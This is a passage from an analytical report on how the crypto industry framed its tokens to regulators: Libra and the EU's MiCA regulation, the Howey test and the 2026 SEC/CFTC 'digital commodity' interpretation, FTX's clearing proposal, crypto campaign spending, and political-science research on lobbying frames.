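In June 2019 Facebook and a group of partners announced Libra, a stablecoin, meaning a digital currency designed to hold a steady value, which they would back with a basket of ordinary currencies. They described it as "a simple global currency" that could empower billions of people, and asked in a video why sending money was not as simple as sending a message. This was an attractive way to describe a payment service to customers, but central bankers saw a private currency from a company with more than two billion users as a potential rival to public money.

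Until then they had not been worried. The EBA had found in January that crypto activity in the EU was limited and did not threaten financial stability, and the European Central Bank (ECB) reached much the same conclusion in a May report. In September a member of the ECB's Executive Board gave a speech on Libra, reminding the audience that the people behind it had recently had to answer to legislators for their handling of personal data. This referred to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. In October the FATF, the Financial Stability Board (which monitors the world financial system for the G20) and a committee of central banks all published papers on stablecoins.

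No Libra coin was ever issued. The partners renamed the project Diem and abandoned it in January 2022. Officials were reacting to what a network could do at the size Facebook had told them it hoped to reach. The company's description gave them a reason to act and did not mislead them.

The Commission also changed its approach. In March 2019 the working group's organiser believed that officials wanted to fit tokens into existing laws. By December a Commission official was telling the group about intense international discussions and plans for new legislation, and in September 2020 the Commission proposed a separate regulation for crypto markets. About a fifth of the draft concerned "asset-referenced" tokens, the category Libra would have belonged to, so firms that had never planned a global currency faced rules that officials had written with one in mind.

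The group tried to separate its members' products from Facebook's. In 2020 it told the Financial Stability Board that a global stablecoin could endanger the financial system, but that "normal" stablecoins could not. When a Commission official described a plan to sort tokens into payment, investment and utility tokens (which work like vouchers for a service), a member replied that firms could easily turn any token into a payment token. Another member had earlier asked how anyone could tell whether €200 in a wallet was for a holiday or for investment. Both made a fair point about how people use money, but a law can also classify a product by what its issuer promises, as MiCA does for stablecoins.

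### Which tokens became "funds"

MiCA divides crypto-assets into three groups. E-money tokens aim to match the value of a single official currency, such as the euro. Asset-referenced tokens follow a mix of currencies or something else, such as gold. The remaining group includes utility tokens and bitcoin, which has no issuer. Only e-money tokens count as e-money, and therefore as funds under PSD2. American crypto firms have instead fought over whether their tokens are securities or commodities.

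The working group called the dividing line an "artificial distinction", because the two kinds of stablecoin work in much the same way. Mastercard, which had no need to win recognition for crypto, also objected in 2021 that people would pay for goods with both kinds of token, but only users of e-money tokens would have PSD2's protections against fraud and lost payments. Frausing concludes that the classification was more political than technical.

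There was also an economic reason to distinguish e-money tokens from basket tokens, since the issuer of an e-money token owes the holder a fixed sum in a particular currency and the issuer of a basket token does not. The EBA had made almost the same distinction in January 2019, before most of the lobbying that Frausing observed. The industry's attempt to present tokens as funds therefore seems to have gained it little that supervisors had not already accepted.

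Officials also chose their words with care. In May 2019 one official told the group that "everybody is creating a definition that supports their policy area". EU law called these products "virtual currencies" in 2018, the FATF preferred "virtual assets", and MiCA uses "crypto-assets". In 2022 the ECB welcomed the change because the old name could make people think the products were currencies.

The draft also barred firms from paying interest to stablecoin holders, so that the public would use stablecoins for payments rather than savings. Members of the group said this would "kill the technology". They were thinking of proof of stake, in which people lock up tokens to help confirm transactions and receive a reward. The group tried to defend interest by pointing to the additional services that e-money firms may offer, and also argued that staking rewards were not interest in the traditional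 sense.

Members blamed the ban on officials' ignorance. But in April 2021 a Council representative told them that some governments feared for their monetary sovereignty if stablecoins took over the functions of national currencies. The ban covered holders of stablecoins, which most proof-of-stake systems do not use for staking. Frausing nevertheless thinks the text left firms in doubt about staking services. The ban stayed in the final law. Officials may have understood the technology well enough and had different goals from the firms.

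The firms knew far more about blockchains than the central banks did, but this did not guarantee that they would get their way. Central banks had their own expertise in money and did not depend on the industry to tell them what a private currency might do. The firms were hardly defeated, though. The group objected to only nine areas of the 126-article draft, and MiCA gave crypto companies a recognised place in European financial law, which they had wanted from the start.

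### Why MiCA has no energy limits

Bitcoin uses proof of work, a system in which computers compete to solve puzzles and consume a great deal of electricity. Critics cited an estimate that a Bitcoin transaction needed 555,000 times as much electricity as a Visa payment. The organiser complained that all the references led back to one website, Digiconomist. The group had support in the Commission on this issue, and in March 2019 an official agreed that it was wrong to judge the whole technology by Bitcoin's environmental record.

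After the Greens gained seats in the European Parliament that May, members feared that lawmakers might ban proof of work. They argued that the electricity kept the network secure, that Bitcoin encouraged the use of renewable energy and that the law should not favour one design over another. In 2021 a member called crypto "one of the greenest industries". MiCA as adopted requires firms to disclose the environmental effects of their tokens but does not limit energy use.

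The group got the result it wanted, but Frausing acknowledges she cannot confirm that its work was the cause. In March 2022, after the last meeting she observed, the Parliament's economic committee rejected wording that would have restricted proof of work, and she was not present for the argument that decided it. Her notes also suggest another explanation. In September 2019, a month before the group issued its paper comparing proof of work with proof of stake, she noted an expectation that the EU would not write climate rules for blockchains because its broader climate policies would cover them.

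Many EU officials also favoured technology-neutral rules for reasons unrelated to crypto. To separate the group's influence from these other causes, a researcher would need to compare many issues and include lobbyists on the opposing side, as studies of frame congruence try to do.

### MiCA in practice

MiCA's rules for stablecoins took effect in June 2024, and the rest followed that December. *Business Implications and Theoretical Integration of the Markets in Crypto-Assets (MiCA) Regulation* (Mkrtchyan and Treiblmaier, 2025) uses interviews with twelve experts to study the regulation's effect on business. The experts expected a single European market, better investor protection and clearer compliance duties, but also difficulties. The interviews are evidence of what people in the industry expected, but they can't establish whether customers are safer.

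Firms already operating under national rules had until 1 July 2026 at the latest to get a MiCA licence. In April ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, told firms without one to carry out their closure plans by that date (*Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA*, 2026). In June ESMA (2026) acknowledged that some significant providers were still not authorised. *ESMA Serves Time on Unauthorised Crypto Providers* (Lambert, 2026) cites the data firm Kaiko's estimate that only about 210 of more than 1,200 previously registered businesses had obtained a licence. Ten jurisdictions had not issued any.

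These figures could mean that the requirements are too demanding, or that many earlier registrations were easy to get and belonged to firms that could not meet a serious standard. They may also exaggerate the drop, because a company that had registered in several countries needs only one MiCA licence to operate across the EU. The consequences for customers are clearer. The Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA issues a public statement reminding unauthorised CASPs of MiCA transitional period* (2026) repeats ESMA's warning that clients of an unlicensed provider do not have MiCA's protections, including those for deposited assets.

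The Commission has already begun to review MiCA and is asking whether the rules still suit a market that banks and other traditional financial firms are entering, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU launches consultation on future of crypto regulation* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026) reports that in October the EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, talked to financial firms, consumer groups and civil society organisations about how MiCA works. Consumer groups had not attended the working group's meetings, where officials heard from the industry.

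## How crypto tokens became commodities in US regulation

Crypto firms in the United States had to fit their tokens into statutes that Congress passed in the 1930s, whereas European firms had a draft law, MiCA, that they could shape. The main dispute in the US was whether selling a token meant selling a security. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares and bonds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or oil. In 2023 the SEC sued the exchange Coinbase, alleging that it dealt in unregistered securities, including SOL, the token of the Solana blockchain. On 17 March 2026 the SEC and the CFTC named SOL and 17 other tokens as "digital commodities", although Congress had not changed the legal test for such tokens since the lawsuit.

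### The Howey test

The Howey test comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about a Florida citrus grove. The W. J. Howey Company had sold strips of the grove, mostly to guests at a nearby resort hotel who knew nothing about growing fruit. Most buyers also signed a contract for a sister company to tend the trees, sell the crop and pay them a share of the profit. The company argued that it was selling land and a farming service. The Court looked at the arrangement as a whole and ruled that it was an "investment contract", a type of security that Congress had listed but not defined in the Securities Act of 1933.

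An investment contract exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The SEC and CFTC restate this test in their joint interpretation, *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), and quote a 1975 ruling that the law depends on economic realities "and not the name appended thereto". In that case, the Court held that "stock" in a New York housing cooperative was not a security because residents had bought it to rent a home. In principle, a firm gains nothing by choosing a convenient name, but somebody still has to decide which facts make up the economic reality, which gives firms room to argue.

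Suppose a start-up sells ten million Boxroom tokens at $1 each before it has built anything. It promises a network on which people will rent out spare disk space for tokens, and it tells buyers that the price should rise once its engineers finish the work. The sale is an investment contract because buyers have invested money, the start-up has pooled it so that they will gain or lose together, and they expect a profit that depends on the engineers' work.

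Three years later the network works, and a student buys 20 tokens from a stranger on an exchange to store her photographs. She isn't relying on anyone's efforts for a profit, so her purchase looks like the housing stock. On the same day a trader buys 20,000 tokens, hoping the price will rise. The founders still write most of the software and own a fifth of the tokens. Lawyers disagree about the trader's purchase, and most of the legal dispute over crypto has been about purchases like it.

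| | If the sale is a security | If the token is only a commodity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main regulator | SEC | CFTC |
| What the seller must publish | Audited accounts, risks and insiders' holdings, unless an exemption applies | Nothing under federal commodities law |
| Trading platforms | Must register with the SEC and follow its rules on custody and conflicts of interest | Need no federal licence for ordinary purchases, though states license money transmitters |
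| Officials' powers | Can review offerings, inspect firms and sue | Can sue over fraud and manipulation, with full powers only over derivatives and some leveraged trades |

The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, defines "commodity" to include farm products and almost anything else on which people trade futures. The CFTC applied this definition to bitcoin in 2015. A token can therefore be a commodity even when someone sells it through an investment contract, just as the land in *Howey* did not itself become a security when sold through one.

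"Commodity" was thus largely a name for whatever fell outside securities law, but it sounded better than "unregulated". It grouped tokens with gold and wheat, which have no issuer and need no prospectus. Unlike Boxroom, bitcoin resembles gold in this respect, because no company sells it or makes promises about it. This is the kind of mimicry Frausing observed in Brussels, and it works best if officials think of bitcoin when they hear "token".

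### From the DAO to "sufficiently decentralized"

The SEC first applied the Howey test to crypto at length in a report on the DAO, a kind of investment fund that ran on software. In 2016 the DAO raised about $150 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Buyers received tokens that let them share the returns and vote on which projects to finance. An attacker then used a flaw in the code to divert about a third of the money. In July 2017 the SEC published its findings instead of suing, and concluded that the tokens were securities. Token holders could vote, but they depended on the founders and on a group of "curators" who decided which proposals reached a vote.

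By then start-ups were raising billions of dollars through similar sales, and many called their tokens "utility tokens". Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chair, told senators in February 2018 that every such offering he had seen was a security. The next month, according to The New York Times, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and other investors met SEC officials to ask for a safe harbour, a promise that the agency would not treat certain tokens as securities.

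In a June 2018 speech, William Hinman, who headed the SEC division that reviews companies' disclosures, argued that a token by itself is no more a security than the orange groves in SEC v. Howey were, and that its legal treatment depends on how people sell it. A token could start out as part of an investment contract and later stop being part of one. If a network became "sufficiently decentralized", so that buyers no longer reasonably expected a particular person or group to do the essential work, later sales might fall outside securities law. Hinman added that, as he understood Ethereum, current sales of ether fell outside it.

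Hinman said he was speaking for himself and did not define "sufficiently". Emails that the SEC later had to release in a lawsuit show that colleagues had warned him before the speech. Some thought his long list of factors went beyond the Howey test and could confuse the market, and the agency's lawyers worried that a statement about ether would make it hard to take a different position later. Their worries were justified, because firms treated the speech as guidance, much as British companies had treated unwritten understandings about AIM's rules, and SEC staff turned its approach into a formal framework in April 2019.

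Founders then had a reason to look decentralised, so they set up foundations and distributed voting tokens, often while continuing to run the project. The legal scholar Carla Reyes examines the underlying language problem in *Emerging Technology's Language Wars: Cryptocurrency* (2023), using corpus linguistics, the computer analysis of large collections of text. She argues that lawmakers, engineers and the public give the same words different technical meanings, and that disputes about definitions also involve disagreements about values. For example, engineers usually call a network "decentralised" if no single computer's failure can stop it, while securities lawyers ask whether buyers depend on anyone's work. A network of thousands of independent computers can therefore meet the engineers' definition but not the lawyers' if one company writes its software.

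Hinman left the SEC at the end of 2020, and in June 2021 a16z announced that he would be an advisory partner to its crypto funds. The appointment shows that the firm valued his knowledge and reputation, but not that he gave the speech as a favour. Carpenter and Moss's caution about the communications commissioner who went to Comcast applies here. The idea also had an innocent source in the Howey test itself, since an investment doesn't meet the test if the investor isn't relying on the efforts of others.

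### Did the old rules fit?

Crypto companies complained for years that the SEC would not write rules for them. They called its approach "regulation by enforcement", meaning that companies learned what the law required only when the SEC sued one of them. In July 2022 Coinbase petitioned the agency for new rules. The SEC refused, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that it had not adequately explained why.

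Part of the companies' case was that registration forms require details of a company's directors, revenue and shareholders, which a network with no company behind it doesn't have. They also complained that the SEC had no clear way to release an issuer from securities law. The SEC accepted this complaint in its fact sheet on the 2026 interpretation, which describes an issuer under the old approach as "forever required to comply" once securities law applied. The companies also argued that people can hardly use a token for payments if everyone who handles it must register as a securities broker.

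Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, replied that the law was clear and that companies simply disliked it. "Not liking the message isn't the same thing as not receiving it," he said in a 2022 speech. He argued that the Supreme Court had written a flexible test so that promoters could not escape it with a new product, and that most tokens had promoters who knew things buyers needed to know, such as how many tokens insiders held and when they could sell. In March 2024 Katherine Failla, the federal judge in the Coinbase case, largely agreed. She allowed most of the SEC's claims to proceed and found that the disputed transactions fit comfortably within nearly eighty years of case law.

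Blockstack, which was building a network for applications, showed that a token company could follow the rules. In 2019 it used an existing exemption to get the SEC's permission to sell up to $28 million of tokens to the public. But the process reportedly took ten months and cost about $2 million, which few start-ups can afford. The industry had a strong case about what the forms demanded and what should happen once a network was running. Its case was much weaker on fundraising, because a company that takes money from strangers and promises to build something closely resembles the arrangement in Howey.

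### Ripple and the split in the courts

The SEC won its early cases against token issuers. The messaging companies Kik and Telegram both lost in 2020, and Telegram agreed to return $1.2 billion to investors. In December 2020 the agency sued Ripple, a payments company that had raised money for years by selling a token called XRP.

In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres treated Ripple's token sales differently depending on the buyer. Hedge funds and other institutions had bought about $729 million of XRP under written contracts. They knew that their money went to Ripple and that Ripple promised to use it to make XRP more valuable, so Torres held that these sales were investment contracts. Ripple had sold about $758 million more on exchanges, where buyers could not tell whether they were paying Ripple or another seller. Torres held that these buyers were not relying on Ripple in the way the test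 for an investment contract requires. She also accepted the industry's argument that a token is not in itself a contract.

The ruling oddly protected professional investors but not ordinary buyers, who usually know less. Within three weeks Jed Rakoff, a judge in the same court, rejected Torres's distinction in a case against Terraform Labs, whose stablecoin had collapsed in 2022. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had not separated buyers in this way, and that promoters can make the same promises to people buying on an exchange. Torres later ordered Ripple to pay $125 million for the institutional sales. Both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025, so no higher court decided which judge was right.

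The industry's arguments thus had some success before the government changed, with Judge Torres, who had life tenure and did not need campaign money. But they failed with Judges Rakoff and Failla, and Gensler's SEC never accepted them.

### FTX's campaign for a different regulator

While Ripple fought the SEC, the exchange FTX tried to win over the CFTC. Sam Bankman-Fried had founded FTX in 2019, and its main exchange operated from the Bahamas. In 2021 FTX's American arm bought LedgerX, a small clearing house that already had a CFTC licence. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a derivative and guarantees that both get paid.

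Customers usually reach a clearing house through a broker. The broker checks that they can afford the trade, collects margin (a deposit against losses) and pays the clearing house if the customer can't. Brokers also contribute to a shared fund that covers larger failures. FTX asked the CFTC to let it clear leveraged trades for the public without brokers. Customers would deposit collateral directly with the clearing house, and software would recalculate their positions every 30 seconds, day and night. If a customer's collateral fell too low, the software would sell the position in steps of 10 per cent until the account was safe. FTX offered to put $250 million of its own money into a guarantee fund.

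Bankman-Fried presented this as better risk management. Traditional clearing houses typically collect margin once or twice a day and close at weekends, so losses can build up before anyone has to pay. FTX's system would stop losses early, and no customer would owe more than they had deposited. These points were fair, and officials could examine them using the application.

The CFTC published the proposal for comment in March 2022 and held a public discussion with experts in May. Terry Duffy, the head of CME Group, the largest American futures exchange, told a House committee that the plan was "glaringly deficient". CME argued that it would remove up to $170 billion of capital available to absorb losses. The futures brokers' trade association raised similar concerns. Farm groups feared that software would close farmers' positions during a brief price swing at night, when nobody was awake to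 add collateral. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also objected. Critics pointed out that automatic selling can push prices down and trigger more automatic selling.

CME and the brokers stood to lose business, and FTX's supporters called them incumbents protecting their fees. But their self-interest was useful to the CFTC, because they understood clearing as well as FTX did and had good reason to look for weak points in its proposal. Coglianese and colleagues expect this benefit when firms in an industry have different interests.

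FTX also backed the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman introduced in August 2022. The bill would have given the CFTC power over ordinary purchases of digital commodities as well as derivatives. Large exchanges whose staff knew the agency stood to benefit, and FTX had hired Mark Wetjen, a former acting CFTC chair. Developers of decentralised finance, software that lets people trade without a central company, complained that the bill would burden them and favour exchanges like FTX. Rostin Behnam, then the CFTC's chair, later told senators that he and his staff had met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in 14 months about the clearing application.

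In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in FTT, a token created by FTX. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them because it had passed billions of dollars of their deposits to Alameda, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. FTX then withdrew the CFTC application. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

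Investigators also found that FTX programmers had exempted Alameda, the company's most important customer, from automatic selling on the main exchange, although Bankman-Fried had offered officials software that would treat every customer alike. The collapse did not test the system in the application, because LedgerX was a separate business and its customers' money was intact. But it exposed a danger that FTX's description had left out. The application concerned losses between customers and a clearing house, while the fatal risk was that the owner would take the deposits.

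The CFTC had little chance of finding this because it had no authority over the Bahamian exchange, and the objectors didn't find it either. But the agency had asked for outside criticism and had still not approved the plan when FTX failed, so slow, fairly ordinary oversight worked better than a quick decision would have. Both sides then used the collapse in the argument over classification. Gensler took it as more evidence that exchanges should obey existing law, while Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, blamed the SEC for driving Americans to offshore exchanges by failing to provide clear rules.

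### What a16z proposed and what the agencies adopted

Donald Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to dismiss Gensler, who left office on the day of Trump's inauguration. The next day the SEC's acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a Crypto Task Force. The agency dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025. In April, Paul Atkins, who had co-chaired a crypto trade group's work on tokens, became chairman.

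The task force asked for advice on how to classify tokens, and a16z replied on 13 March 2025. The firm's main proposal was to classify them by who controlled the network rather than by whose efforts buyers relied on. It argued that under Hinman's approach, founders who kept improving a network risked keeping its token a security, while those who stopped work or hid it were safer. Control is also easier to check than reliance, because officials can count votes and tokens. That month a16z also published a classification of tokens with seven categories. The most important was "network tokens", which draw their value mainly from the operation of a blockchain.

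The SEC and the CFTC issued their joint interpretation a year later, sorting tokens into digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools, stablecoins and digital securities (*SEC Clarifies the Application of Federal Securities Laws to Crypto Assets*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, reproducing the list from the SEC's announcement). The agencies treat a token as a digital commodity if it gets its value from the programmed operation of a working crypto system and from supply and demand, rather than from other people's managerial efforts. Their 18 examples include bitcoin, ether, XRP and SOL, the token of Solana. a16z had led a large investment in Solana in 2021.

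The agencies' definition of a digital commodity is close to a16z's definition of a network token, and Atkins used the two names as alternatives in a November 2025 speech. But the SEC's staff had described some tokens in much the same language within a week of a16z's letter, and House members used similar wording in a May 2025 bill, so the resemblance alone doesn't show who borrowed from whom.

The texts differ on when securities law stops applying to a token. Under the interpretation, a token can separate from an investment contract once the issuer has done what it promised, or once the issuer has failed to do so and buyers can no longer reasonably expect it to deliver. a16z's control test is instead most similar to the one in the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, which the House passed in July 2025. According to Amendment's summary of the *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act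 of 2025*, oversight of a token would move from the SEC to the CFTC after its blockchain is certified as "mature", which in the House bill broadly means that no person or group controls it.

| Text | What takes a token out of securities law |
| --- | --- |
| Hinman's speech (2018) | Buyers no longer expect a particular person or group to do the essential work |
| a16z's proposal (2025) | No person or group controls the network |
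| House version of the CLARITY Act (2025) | The blockchain qualifies as "mature", mainly because nobody controls it |
| SEC and CFTC interpretation (2026) | The issuer has kept its promises, or buyers can no longer expect it to |

The tests can give different results for Boxroom, whose founders have, after three years, built everything they promised but still write most of the software and own a fifth of the tokens. Under Hinman's approach, the token might well remain within securities law. Under a control test, the answer depends on how much power the founders' share gives them, and the House bill generally sets the threshold at 20 per cent. Under the interpretation, the token can leave securities law even if the founders still dominate the network, because they have kept their promises. Here the agencies gave issuers more than a16z had proposed, but they gave less to founders who have given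 up control and still owe buyers a promised upgrade, since that promise can keep the token tied to an investment contract.

a16z also had a category for "company-backed tokens", whose value depends on a business that one company runs, and the firm considered these much closer to securities. FTX's own FTT fits the description. The agencies have no separate category for them, so officials must examine what each issuer promised.

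The SEC and CFTC repeat the phrase "regulation by enforcement" and cite five requests for guidance when they explain why they acted. Two of the requests came from Coinbase, and the others came from a16z, the trading app Robinhood and the main trade association for Wall Street securities firms. None came from a consumer group. However, the task force received more than 300 written submissions from academics, individual investors and companies. The agencies cite speeches by two SEC commissioners, not company documents, for the complaint about enforcement, and the officials who now ran the SEC had held this view for years.

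The agencies also narrowed the Howey test slightly. Earlier SEC statements had suggested that an investment contract might not need a common enterprise, but the interpretation requires one. This helps anyone who argues that scattered buyers on an exchange have no shared venture with the issuer.

The interpretation took effect on 23 March 2026, and the agencies invited comments only afterwards. Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, warns that the interpretation does not necessarily bind courts and does not settle how state securities laws apply. A judge could still follow Rakoff, and a later SEC could change its position as quickly as this one did. Cahill's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, another law firm's guide, attributes the interpretation to a "materially changed regulatory posture" under Atkins.

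The SEC has since proposed rules of its own. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) describes two exemptions from registration that the agency put forward in August. One would cover token sales of up to $5 million over four years, and the other would cover sales of up to $75 million. The first resembles a three-year grace period that Hester Peirce, a Republican commissioner, suggested in 2020 to give founders time to build a network.

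### The unfinished work in Congress

Congress has settled the status of one kind of token, the payment stablecoin pegged to the dollar. Under the GENIUS Act of July 2025, payment stablecoins from approved issuers are neither securities nor commodities. Issuers must back them fully with cash and other safe assets and, as in the EU, may not pay interest on them. Bank regulators supervise the issuers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has issued its main rules under the Act. The Act and the rules take effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), and the agency will write rules on money laundering separately.

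The CLARITY Act would do the same for most other tokens. It would also create registration and customer protection rules that the CFTC currently has no power to impose on commodity exchanges. The House passed it 294 to 134, with 78 Democrats in favour, and the Senate Banking Committee approved its version 15 to 9 in May 2026, according to Coin360.

The CLARITY Act then stalled in the Senate. Democrats wanted ethics rules to cover the president and his family, who have crypto businesses. A week before the vote, *Senate Republicans say crypto bill likely to fail* (Everett, 2026) reported little movement. *Cloture Filed on CLARITY Act Motion to Proceed* (Daniel, Sibbitt et al., 2026) lists other open disputes, over legal protection for software developers, the part of the bill on commodities, and rewards for customers, which banks wanted to restrict. Supporters needed 60 votes to begin the debate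 and fell short on 15 September, according to *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (PYMNTS, 2026).

The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reports that in mid-November Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of the bill's main Republican backers, was still arguing that it closed a token loophole that Democrats had pointed out. *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026) summarises an industry study that rates passage by the January deadline as possible but unlikely.

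### How much did the framing achieve?

The industry used much the same arguments from 2018 to 2026, and the SEC's leaders rejected them for most of that time. The SEC changed its position within 14 months of a change of president. Argument alone is unlikely to explain this, because mostly different officials were making the decisions. Uyeda and Peirce had criticised the SEC's approach while they were in the minority, and the election put their side in charge.

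Campaign spending is the obvious rival explanation. Fairshake, funded mainly by Coinbase, Ripple and a16z, is a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections, including about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Few of their advertisements mentioned crypto. Stigler described this kind of influence, which did not depend on convincing anyone that a token resembles gold.

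But Fairshake's effect is hard to isolate. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by eleven, so he may well have lost anyway. Fairshake also stayed out of the presidential race, which decided who would run the SEC. Crypto donors gave to Trump's campaign separately, and his family had its own crypto venture by September 2024, so he had both political and personal financial reasons to favour the industry.

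House votes suggest that the commodity frame had gained support before the November 2024 election. In May 2024, the House passed an earlier bill to divide tokens between the SEC and the CFTC, with 71 Democrats in favour. The CLARITY Act won 78 Democratic votes a year later. Some of the 71 may have feared that the industry would spend against them, since Fairshake had already spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat, in a Senate primary. Still, most of the Democratic support came before the industry's biggest election successes.

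Legislators and officials also had their own reasons to favor the word "commodity". The congressional agriculture committees oversee the CFTC, so the label gave them some oversight of a new industry. Behnam, a Democrat, repeatedly asked Congress for more power over crypto markets.

Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, report that the industry spent roughly $200 million on the 2026 elections and about half a billion dollars over two election cycles. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, counts only the political committees and finds that Fairshake's network spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats. Crypto groups spent more than $60 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won decisively.

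Fairshake could still report victories in 29 of its 34 races, but most of the races that crypto and AI groups entered were for safe seats, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Lang and Price also report that some progressive Democrats successfully attacked their primary opponents for crypto ties. Fairshake had $193 million in hand in January (Fortune, 2026), but the Senate still blocked the CLARITY Act eight months later.

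The same companies supplied both the campaign money and the legal arguments, so no one can fully separate the effects of the two. The change came when it did mainly because of the presidential election and the appointments that followed. Framing seems to have had more influence on what the new officials did. Within about a year, they adopted a classification much like the one the industry had developed, with categories, examples and a route out of securities law, when they could have just stopped suing and left the law alone. Lawyers, investors and sympathetic commissioners had worked out these ideas when they were still out of favour.

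The framing also changed what opponents argued about. In 2018 the debate was over whether nearly all tokens were securities. By September 2026 the Democrats' central demand on the CLARITY Act concerned the president's family, and much of the dispute over tokens was about how to divide them between two regulators and close loopholes. Few senators still defended Gensler's view that existing law already covered almost everything.

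## Measuring whose arguments officials take up

The crypto firms' campaigns in Brussels and Washington left a detailed record of what one industry told officials, but that record doesn't show how often such arguments succeed or whether business does better than its critics. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing dozens or hundreds of policy decisions. Some check whether officials describe an issue as lobbyists do. Others check whether lobbyists got the outcome they wanted, or whether an agency changed a rule after people commented on it. The results are less one-sided than either industry or its critics tend to suggest.

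### Frame congruence in the European Commission

Boräng and Naurin (2015) studied 55 legislative proposals that the European Commission put forward between 2008 and 2010. They used 144 face-to-face interviews with Commission officials and lobbyists to measure what they call frame congruence, the degree to which an official and a lobbyist describe the same proposal in the same terms.

Proposals on biotechnology and consumer safety share little vocabulary, so Boräng and Naurin sorted frames by whose interests the speaker invoked. A carmaker opposing an emissions limit, for example, could say that the limit will cut its profits (a self-regarding frame), that its suppliers' workers will lose their jobs (other-regarding), that the whole country will pay more for transport (public-regarding), or that, on principle, governments should not choose between technologies (ideal-regarding).

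Business did not win everywhere. Lobbyists found it harder to promote narrow, self-interested frames when a wider range of affected interests took part in the debate over a proposal, and this helped civil society groups. The Libra episode fits this pattern, since crypto firms found it harder to make their case after central banks joined the debate.

Business frames matched officials' frames more often as media coverage of EU proposals increased. Business dominated that coverage, although one might expect publicity to help campaigners, who have little else to work with. In Boräng and Naurin's worked example, the media variable has a value of 6, and the predicted probability of a match is 46 per cent for civil society lobbyists and 13 per cent for business. Since they found that publicity favours business, a value of 6 must mean that the proposal received little coverage.

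The sample is small for conclusions of this kind. Of the 144 interviews, 89 were with lobbyists, 18 of whom belonged to neither camp. That leaves about 70 business and civil society lobbyists across 55 proposals. Congruence also doesn't prove that a lobbyist persuaded an official, since both may have picked up the same terms from the newspapers. A lobbyist who practises strategic translation deliberately borrows terms the official already uses. This produces high congruence without changing anybody's mind, although it may still change what the official decides to do.

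In *Information or Context*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall ask why some lobbyists end up closer than others to the Commission's position. They argue that supplying information works best when the official and the lobbyist already belong to the same policy community. If they are right, the capture through information that Wagner describes and the capture through social ties that Kwak describes strengthen each other.

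Business may also have less say over which subjects officials discuss. The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* describes research on 56 EU issues, based on interviews with 37 Commission officials and 148 interest representatives and on 818 media articles. Citizen groups were more successful than business at getting issues onto the agenda. Business could still have strong influence later, because campaigners can persuade the Commission to act on a problem and companies can then provide most of the explanation of how the product works.

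### Lobbying in camps

Junk and Rasmussen studied whether more than 600 business organisations, campaign groups and trade unions got the policies they wanted on 50 issues in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They used newspaper articles to record whether each organisation defended its position by appealing to priorities such as safety, the economy, the environment or rights.

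An organisation's success depended on the framing of its whole camp, meaning everyone who wanted the same result. Its own framing had no significant effect. In one model, the predicted chance of success rose from 26 per cent for the least united camp to 65 per cent for the most united. In another, it rose from 41 to 63 per cent when the camp's main frame, rather than some other frame, came to dominate the debate.

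The crypto working group in Brussels therefore had good reason to agree on its message before each guest arrived. A single firm with a clever comparison probably achieves little until others repeat it. But a strong argument could explain both why lobbyists agree and why they succeed, since lobbyists with an obvious safety case will all make it, and officials may accept it because it is correct. Newspaper articles also leave out whatever lobbyists said in private. An organisation counts as successful if it gets what it wanted, even if officials would have done the same without hearing from anyone.

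A researcher can partly get around this last problem by comparing officials' positions before and after the debate. Klüver and Mahoney do this in *Measuring interest group framing strategies in public policy debates*, with case studies of EU environmental and transport policy. They analyse the language of interest groups' position papers and official documents by computer to identify every participating group's frame without interviews. They then measure how far decision-makers moved towards each group's position. Suppose hauliers discuss longer lorries as a question of cost, while residents' groups discuss them as a question of safety. If the Commission's text moves towards the hauliers between the first and last drafts, the cost frame looks more effective.

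The method cannot show whether the hauliers caused the movement, but it rules out that officials agreed with them from the start. Its other weakness is that lobbyists don't choose frames at random. *Framing in context*, by Klüver, Mahoney and Opper, examines what determines their choice during the drafting of EU policy. If groups choose frames they expect officials to like, the frames that seem to work best may be the ones that already suited officials.

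### Comments on American rules

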